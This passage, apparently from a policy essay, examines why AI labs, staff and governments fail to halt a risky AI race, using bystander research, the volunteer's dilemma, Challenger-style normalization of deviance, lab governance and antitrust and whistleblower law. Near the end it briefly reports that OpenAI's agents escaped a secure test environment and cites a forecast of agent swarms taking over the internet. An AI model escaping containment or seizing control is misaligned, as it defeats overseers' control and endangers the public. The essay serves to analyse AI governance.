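1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84%

which is about as good as a single listener who knows he is alone. Now suppose that each of five companies has a 31% chance of halting its most dangerous work, and that the danger remains unless all of them do. The chance of that is

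0.31⁵ ≈ 0.3%

One person is enough to raise an alarm, and several people at the labs have raised it. Stopping a race takes nearly everybody.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) turned the bystander's problem into a game. Imagine that N engineers all know that their company botched a safety test. If any of them reports it, everyone gains b, but whoever reports it loses c, perhaps in her manager's goodwill. Because c is smaller than b, each engineer would report the test if she were sure that nobody else would, but she would rather someone else did.

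Say that the engineers can't confer and that each stays quiet with the same probability q. For this to be stable, reporting and staying quiet must be equally attractive. An engineer who reports gets b − c for certain. One who stays quiet gets b unless all N − 1 of her colleagues stay quiet too. So

b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1))

which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that nobody reports is q multiplied by itself N times:

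(c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If reporting costs a quarter of what it gains each person, the numbers are as follows.

| Engineers who know | Chance that a given engineer reports | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 25% |

Each additional engineer who knows reduces the others' effort by slightly more than the newcomer adds, so the company would be better off if only two people had known.

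Real people only partly follow this pattern. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) reviews experiments in which individuals volunteered less often in bigger groups, yet somebody almost always volunteered in large groups. One experiment used the same cost ratio as the table. People volunteered 51% of the time in pairs and 26% of the time in groups of six. If their choices were independent, nobody volunteered in about 24% of the pairs and 17% of the groups of six. The formula gives 6% and 19%, so it was nearly right for groups of six but far too low for pairs, and it predicted a rise with group size where the experiment showed a fall.

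Guha proposes that a minority of people always assume nobody else will act, and so always volunteer. A larger group is more likely to include such a person. Jacob Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo may be two examples. Frontier labs have large staffs, so this research gives little reason to expect that everyone would keep quiet about a serious danger because they assumed someone else would speak up.

The game also assumes that a report works. If the engineer thinks it has only a one-in-five chance of changing anything, her expected gain is 0.2b, less than the 0.25b she loses by reporting. She will keep quiet even if she is the only person who knows. The number of colleagues has nothing to do with her silence, though from outside it looks like diffusion of responsibility. Telling her that she is personally responsible won't help much, because she needs a manager who reads reports.

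Diekmann found a definitive answer only for a version of the game in which the players can talk freely and agree on who will act. Engineers on the same team can do this informally, but the heads of rival labs have to consider antitrust law.

### Many hands at work

Unlike bystanders, the staff of an AI company build the thing they may be worried about. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government. So many officials contribute to a decision, each in a small way, that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. At a lab, one team might collect the data, another train the model, another test it and another plan the launch. Each team could do its part conscientiously and the release could still be reckless, because nobody's job was to ask whether the whole project was a good idea.

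Thompson thought individuals could still be blamed, and he wanted to judge each by what they contributed, what they knew and whether they were free to do otherwise. He rejected the habit of blaming whoever is at the top, who may not have known, or the organization as a whole, which leaves no one in particular to answer for it. He gave little weight to the excuse that somebody else would have done it.

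The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people who take part in harm avoid feeling guilty about it. In his account, we normally hold back from cruelty because we would think badly of ourselves afterwards, but certain ways of thinking, which he called moral disengagement, switch this restraint off. A person can appeal to a worthy cause, describe the harm in bland words, compare it with something worse, play down its consequences, dehumanize or blame the victims, say that his superiors decided, or spread the blame across a group.

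AI examples of the items on Bandura's list are easy to find. The worthy cause is curing diseases, the worse alternative is a careless rival, and a catastrophe becomes a "risk factor". Axios reported that when OpenAI's Dean Ball acknowledged the company's lack of a policy for reporting incidents, he added, "And we're not alone in this." The remark spreads the blame among competitors, but it may also have been true. Bandura's list is hard to use as an accusation because believing that a rival is more careless soothes a guilty conscience whether or not the belief is true. A critic who notices the soothing still has to show that the belief is false.

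Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* disaster describes how engineers gradually came to accept a flaw. The joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets relied on rubber rings to hold in hot gas, and the designers had assumed the gas would never damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that it had. They analyzed the damage, concluded that the ring had sealed the joint with a wide margin, and accepted it. When they found damage again, they had a precedent for accepting it. By 1985 damage was common, and worse damage than before could still seem routine.

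The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched on January 28, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its boosters, advised against flying in unusually cold weather. NASA's managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. A booster joint failed and seven astronauts died. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the managers had largely followed the rules, although she had expected to find that they broke them to keep to a schedule. She found that years of small, well-documented decisions had moved the limits of what was acceptable, a process she called the normalization of deviance.

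Something similar may be happening at the labs. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed its definition of dramatically accelerated progress, and a few months later it told investors that it might soon meet even the narrower definition. Anthropic had arguments for the change, but NASA's engineers also had arguments every time. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack is a better sign, because the company paused parts of its development instead of carrying on with a new precedent, at least while the pause lasted.

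Most of the people Vaughan studied, however, came to believe that the joint was safe enough to fly. Normalization therefore removes the gap between belief and conduct by making people less worried rather than by changing what they do. It might explain why an engineer who would have been horrified five years ago is now calm, but it can't explain Evan Hubinger or Jakub Pachocki, who remain alarmed and are still at work.

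### Staff, companies and governments

An engineer at a frontier lab can tell herself that the leaders have seen more evidence than she has, and that the company employs a safety team to catch what she misses. Neither thought is unreasonable, but the safety team may see its job as giving advice, and the leaders may be reassured that hundreds of engineers haven't objected. For months, OpenAI's superalignment team couldn't get enough chips, yet its existence probably reassured many people elsewhere in the company.

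The 1,171 employees who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI addressed it to the US government. Most of them couldn't slow their own company down, so this was sensible. But it was a little odd for a few signers, including Pachocki, because they help decide what their companies train next.

None of this proves that staff would act differently if they felt more responsible. Nobody has run a bystander experiment inside an AI lab. Some employees don't believe in the danger, and many see their work as just a job. The people who feel most responsible may refuse to join or may leave, as Coxon did. Those who remain will then seem to feel less responsible because they share the responsibility, when the actual reason is that the people who felt it most are gone.

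Companies in turn point to their rivals and ask governments to restrain everyone, which the incentives of a race may justify. The duty to protect shareholders' money is another reason a company does less than the people in it might want. Shareholders lose their whole investment in either a bankruptcy or an extinction, so someone whose job is to protect that money has no professional reason to prefer bankruptcy to a gamble with everybody's lives, however much she would prefer it personally. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means that its directors must weigh shareholders' interests against its stated mission and the interests of the people it affects, but the law lets the directors decide how much weight to give each.

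Responsibility passes last to governments, which cite foreign rivals as a reason not to stop. In September 2026, the week Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". An official in Beijing could make the same argument about the Americans. If an engineer defers to her managers, they defer to the US government, and it waits for China to pause, the decision is left to Chinese officials who may be waiting for the United States to pause first.

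Bessent may be right about China, in which case his remark was a forecast and not an evasion. But he stated as fact something that governments can investigate by asking the other side what it would accept and how anyone could check. Ball was even vaguer when he wrote that a real loss of control "is entirely possible if we do not act". He didn't specify who "we" are, so everybody can agree with him without taking responsibility for acting.

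### Who can say stop?

On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company in 2023 and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. On November 17, four of the six directors did so. They said he had not been consistently candid with them, but didn't cite any particular danger from AI. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. He was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

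This is usually described as a failure by the board, but it also shows the limits of the board's power. The directors could remove a man from his post, but they couldn't make 700 people work for his replacement, and a rival with money and computers was ready to hire them. If the directors had ordered a halt to training because they feared a catastrophe, the staff might have been more sympathetic, or might have left just as quickly.

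OpenAI has since put a narrower power in writing. When it restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its safety and security committee could require precautions, up to halting the release of a model. It is less clear whether the committee could stop the company from training a model or using it internally, where much of the danger that Pachocki describes would arise.

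Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special shares that carry power but no money. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one, which lets its trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The other share, which the seven founders hold through a jointly owned company, gives them 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

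Anthropic's trustees can advise and choose directors, but the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. The trust could block important decisions, according to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report that appeared shortly before the prospectus, but that claim needs some qualification. To stop a training run against Amodei's wishes, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors they had chosen, and those directors would then have to overrule or dismiss him.

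Even that route was unreliable just before the listing. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) worked out that the trust was entitled to four of the board's seven seats but had left one empty since May. That left three directors from the trust and three others, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, had the deciding vote in a tie, so for several months the trust, which was meant to be able to outvote him, couldn't have done so without help from one of the other directors.

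Others can also overrule the trust. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, which *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls "a kind of failsafe". After reading the 2026 prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. (Employees have their own class of share, which votes only on certain limited matters.) Roughly the same coalition, popular leaders backed by their staff, defeated OpenAI's board, but at Anthropic it wouldn't need to threaten to resign.

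This failsafe is defensible, because trustees can be foolish too, and a handful of outsiders with no stake in a company worth over a trillion dollars ought to answer to somebody. But it is weakest in the case where people most want a trust, when the founders and staff are all wrongly convinced that they should carry on.

In late October, Anthropic's trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with a fifth seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. They could certainly recognize a scandal, but it is harder to imagine them telling Anthropic's researchers that a model is too dangerous to train unless some of those researchers told them first. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the board does have a safety and risk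 committee, whose members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

### Chief executives are not bystanders

A few people hold most of the control at the top of these companies, so shared control hardly explains why nobody stops. Four of Anthropic's seven founders can decide how to vote the founders' special share. Musk controls SpaceX, and Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta. Altman has no such share, but any director who considers opposing him knows that when the board fired him in November 2023, he returned within days and most of the directors who had removed him left. A chief executive also doesn't need a shareholder vote to postpone a training run. Amodei delayed one that same autumn, and nobody stopped him.

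A leader in that position resembles the students who believed they alone had heard the seizure, all of whom went for help. If diffusion of responsibility were the main reason labs don't stop, the companies with the most concentrated control should be the most cautious. But Meta and SpaceX's AI business had two of the worst safety grades in the industry in 2025. Their grades don't support the theory, although two companies are weak evidence and Zuckerberg doesn't seem to think there is an emergency.

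Thompson's questions are also uncomfortable for chief executives. Amodei contributes more to what Anthropic builds than almost anyone, and he knows about the danger. That leaves the claim that he isn't free to do otherwise because his rivals would carry on. This argument about consequences might be correct, but it doesn't mean he has lost track of his own part among many contributors.

The heads of the labs do look like bystanders in one respect. Any of them could have been the first to propose a slowdown in public without giving up much. Amodei proposed his plan eight months after he and Hassabis spoke at Davos, and rivals endorsed it within a day. This pattern fits a volunteer's dilemma, in which each person waits for someone else to act. Amodei says that AI began to speed up only in the summer, which would explain much of the delay.

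The theory fits Hassabis best. He runs Google DeepMind, but he answers to Pichai, who answers to Alphabet's board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half of Alphabet's shareholder votes in 2025. If Hassabis wanted to stop, he would have to convince several people, each of whom could reasonably think the decision belonged to one of the others.

At present, a person who wants Anthropic to stop knows whom to ask, but responsibility there may become similarly spread out. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the founders' share of the vote follows the split among ordinary shareholders if most founders can't agree on how to use it, and it disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL reports that the directors will then serve staggered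 three-year terms. Control will rest with trustees who choose most of the directors, directors who supervise a chief executive, and investors who vote on the remaining directors.

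## What could bring conduct into line with belief?

The right remedy depends on why people act against their beliefs. A chief executive who already knows that his rivals are frightened will learn nothing from a survey of their fears, and an engineer whose manager ignores her reports needs more than a promise that she won't be fired for writing them. The remedy with the best evidence is telling people what their peers believe, and that evidence comes from a study of Saudi husbands.

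### Telling people what their peers think

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) studied 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, where husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives work. The men came in groups of 30 from the same neighborhood, and on average each knew 15 of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters underestimated how many in their own group had agreed, even though the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

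The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true number. Every man could then either take a gift card or sign his wife up for a job-matching app. Among the men who were not told the number, 23% chose the app. Telling them raised this by nine percentage points, and the whole effect came from men who had guessed too low. Three to five months later, the wives of the men who were told were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home (up ten points from 6%) and to have had an interview (up five points from 1%). The study was too small to show whether more of them had found work.

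Husbands reported these later results by phone, so some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. A second experiment avoids this problem. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either phoning from home or interviewing people in malls for 20% more pay. The company told some of the women that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home, and about 33% of them chose the malls, compared with 18% of the women who heard nothing about men's views. The company's records confirm that more of the informed women turned up. A later survey of students, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, found largely the same misperception, but different patterns when it asked about the effect on the family.

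The remedy is weaker for the heads of AI labs, mostly because their situation differs from that of these husbands. A wife can take a job whether or not her neighbor does, and her husband mainly risks his neighbors' disapproval, which he fears less once he knows that they approve. A lab that slows down loses ground to rivals that don't, even if they all approve. Its chief executive needs to know what the others will do, and a rival could gain by lying about that.

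Bursztyn and colleagues also found that men misjudged each other a lot if they rarely discussed the subject, but very little if they discussed it often. AI leaders discuss the danger constantly, so they may not misjudge each other much either. Some of their disagreement is real, and a survey would only confirm it. Three days after Amodei's September essay, Jensen Huang told a conference in San Francisco to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

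The remedy looks more promising for staff. A lab has thousands of employees, so their answers can stay anonymous, and the penalty for speaking up is partly social. The Institute for Gender and the Economy suggests that employers experiment with how they share staff survey results, though it cautions that the Saudi effect may not carry over. A lab could ask employees how dangerous they think their work is and what they think their colleagues would say, then publish both answers by rank. This would cost almost nothing and would show whether worry rises or falls with seniority. It wouldn't slow AI development by itself, because most respondents have no say over training runs.

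### Promising to stop if the others do

Leaders in a race need assurance about each other's conduct, and they usually offer it through a conditional commitment, a promise to slow down if others do. Anthropic floated one in June 2026, provided that its peers around the world agreed and somebody could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Altman said in July that he had discussed the need for pacing with the White House and that OpenAI had helped word the staff petition, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By the evening of September 12, the heads of four labs had all endorsed a slower pace.

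A promise to slow down if others do is attractive because the leader making it never has to slow down alone. For the same reason, a leader who has no wish to slow down can make the promise, confident that somebody will refuse, and look responsible without having to act on it.

A deal among AI labs to slow down is much more likely to start if it doesn't require every lab to join. Suppose each of five labs has an independent 80% chance of agreeing. If the deal needs all five, it has a 33% chance of starting (0.8⁵). If it needs only four, the chance rises to 74%. Climate negotiators used this approach for the Kyoto Protocol, which took effect once 55 countries had ratified it, including enough rich ones to account for 55% of the rich countries' 1990 emissions. It came into force in 2005 without the United States, and global emissions kept rising. The effectiveness of a slowdown without Meta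 would similarly depend on how quickly Meta could catch up.

Nobody has published an offer this precise. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes Anthropic as wanting a "lawful, verifiable way" for companies to pace how they "release powerful models". Read literally, this would let every company keep training models it hasn't released, which are the ones that most worry Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could make a much more informative offer about its 14-day wait before using a new model in research. For example, it could promise to extend the wait to 60 days as soon as OpenAI and Google do the same.

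Someone has to check that the parties keep any such deal, which is the main purpose of the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf objected that bank supervisors have an effect only because a government can impose serious penalties (Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). His objection holds if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because an evaluator can then only document cheating and penalties are essential. In an assurance game, it is enough for an evaluator to confirm that the others have stopped.

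### Is it legal to slow down together?

On September 18, six days after the endorsements, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in federal court in California. They allege that the public exchange between the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

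The plaintiffs object to what they call "collective restraint", Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. They also cite the July petition as a sign of earlier coordination, but it seems weak evidence because the signers were asking the government to act. The plaintiffs also consider AI dangerous, and their lead lawyer said it "could kill us all" if private agreements among the companies decide how safe it is.

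They will have to prove that there was an agreement. Four executives praising an essay on the same day could be the result of a deal, or of all four having read it. If there was an agreement, good intentions may not help the companies. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The justices held that Congress, not the engineers, decides whether competition is harmful.

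Amodei had foreseen the problem, writing that the government didn't need to take part in talks between labs but would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver. His claim is more plausible for sharing safety methods than for agreeing on a pace of development.

A formal exemption would have drawbacks, because exemptions tend to outlast the reasons for them and this one would go to some of the richest companies in the world. Regulators could instead publish guidance on which talks they would not sue over, but private citizens, such as the September plaintiffs, could still sue for three times their losses.

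Since the 1980s, American companies that notify the government of a joint research venture have faced only single damages, rather than triple, if they later lose an antitrust case over it. Congress could offer similar limited protection for agreements on the pace of AI development, perhaps with an expiry date.

On September 4, two weeks before the lawsuit, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter calling on all frontier labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. A lab that did so would have been doing roughly what the subscribers say is illegal, and the letter would be no defense in federal court.

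### Protecting people who speak up

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists and don't have to show that anyone broke a law. The 2024 open letter had criticized existing whistleblower protections for focusing on illegal activity. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it.

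The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might well have fallen outside it. It applies to reports made to officials or to people with authority inside the company, but not to posts on X. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025, would extend protection nationwide to employees and contractors whatever their role, and would stop companies from making them waive it.

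Older federal laws also protect employees of listed companies who report fraud on shareholders, and Anthropic's staff gained this protection in November. An engineer there who thinks the prospectus misleads investors about a danger now has some legal protection for saying so. OpenAI's staff do not yet have it because the company decided not to list in 2026.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. An employer who punishes someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason. The directive also protects people who go public if they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent. It covers only breaches of EU law, but the Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so many safety worries could qualify. A larger limitation is that most frontier lab staff work outside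 the EU, in California or London.

None of this removes the ordinary reasons for silence. A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatures from July 28 lists 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. OpenAI had helped write the petition, and several senior executives had signed it, yet almost a quarter of signers withheld their names. They can hardly have feared a lawsuit. They may have worried about how future employers, investors or strangers on the internet would react, and no whistleblower law covers those worries.

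### Suing leaders over their own warnings

The subscribers' antitrust complaint relies heavily on what four leaders said in public on a single day. Someone could similarly use the leaders' warnings about extinction in a lawsuit to halt the development of dangerous models, perhaps under California's laws against unfair business practices.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers wouldn't let Musk's lawyers have Stuart Russell repeat other people's estimates of extinction risk, because they were hearsay. The warnings would avoid this problem, since courts generally admit a party's own statements as evidence against it. If Amodei says 25%, a plaintiff suing Anthropic can use that as evidence without finding an expert to defend the number.

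It remains a guess, though, even if a court admits it as evidence. Private plaintiffs suing under California's main unfair-practices law must also show that they have lost money or property, which is difficult when the disaster hasn't happened. Such a suit might achieve more by forcing a company to hand over internal documents than by stopping a training run.

The prospect of such suits could lead executives to warn less. A lawyer would tell a chief executive that any vivid sentence about extinction may be quoted in a complaint and could later help prove that he knowingly disregarded a danger, which is grounds for punitive damages in California. The antitrust suit could similarly discourage executives from answering a rival's proposal in public. But securities law gives listed companies a reason to disclose risks, because investors can sue them for leaving a known risk out of their filings.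 Leaders will probably still warn about AI, but in the vague, impersonal language of a prospectus, such as "concerns have been raised".

If a shop repairs its stairs after a customer falls, American courts generally won't let the customer use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent, because otherwise owners might leave stairs broken. Lawmakers could likewise stop candid warnings about AI from being used to prove negligence, but that would also protect an executive who warns and then does nothing. Strict liability might be a better option. A company would pay for the harm it causes whatever its leaders knew or said, so an honest leader would be no worse off in court than an evasive one.

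No form of liability can make a company pay more than it is worth. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. If one of its models caused a hypothetical $10 trillion of damage, even a perfectly enforced law would make its shareholders bear at most 17.5% of the loss, so they would have little financial reason to prevent the rest. In an extinction they would pay nothing. Lawsuits are therefore a better remedy for harms such as hacked hospitals than for the extinction risk described in the 2023 statement.

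### After the September posts

Politicians in Washington reacted to Coxon within about a day. Axios reported that Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". It also reported that the Republican Ted Cruz, who usually stresses beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

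On September 29, Trump hosted the industry's leaders at the White House, where six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord isn't legally binding, though the administration was considering making it so, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Meta signed two weeks after Zuckerberg said that each lab should set its own pace, which suggests that the accord didn't require anyone to slow down.

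The companies made some changes themselves. Embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic by November, when Amodei wrote that the accord recommended similar steps for everyone. The training delay and the transfer of staff to safety work followed at the end of that month. OpenAI's record is more erratic. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it would slow the development of GPT-6 Astra because of cybersecurity concerns. It released the model in early September. Later that month, Fortune reported, its agents escaped from a secure test environment again, and it paused training for the second time that year. Both pauses followed an accident, so they are better evidence that OpenAI can pause on its own than that it will pause before one happens.

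By early December the labs had not announced a common pace, and none had given up on self-improving AI, which was Coxon's main complaint. Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI. Amodei estimated in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet between March and September 2027. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticized his earlier plan to start with transparency and add binding rules later, pointing out that California took almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law.
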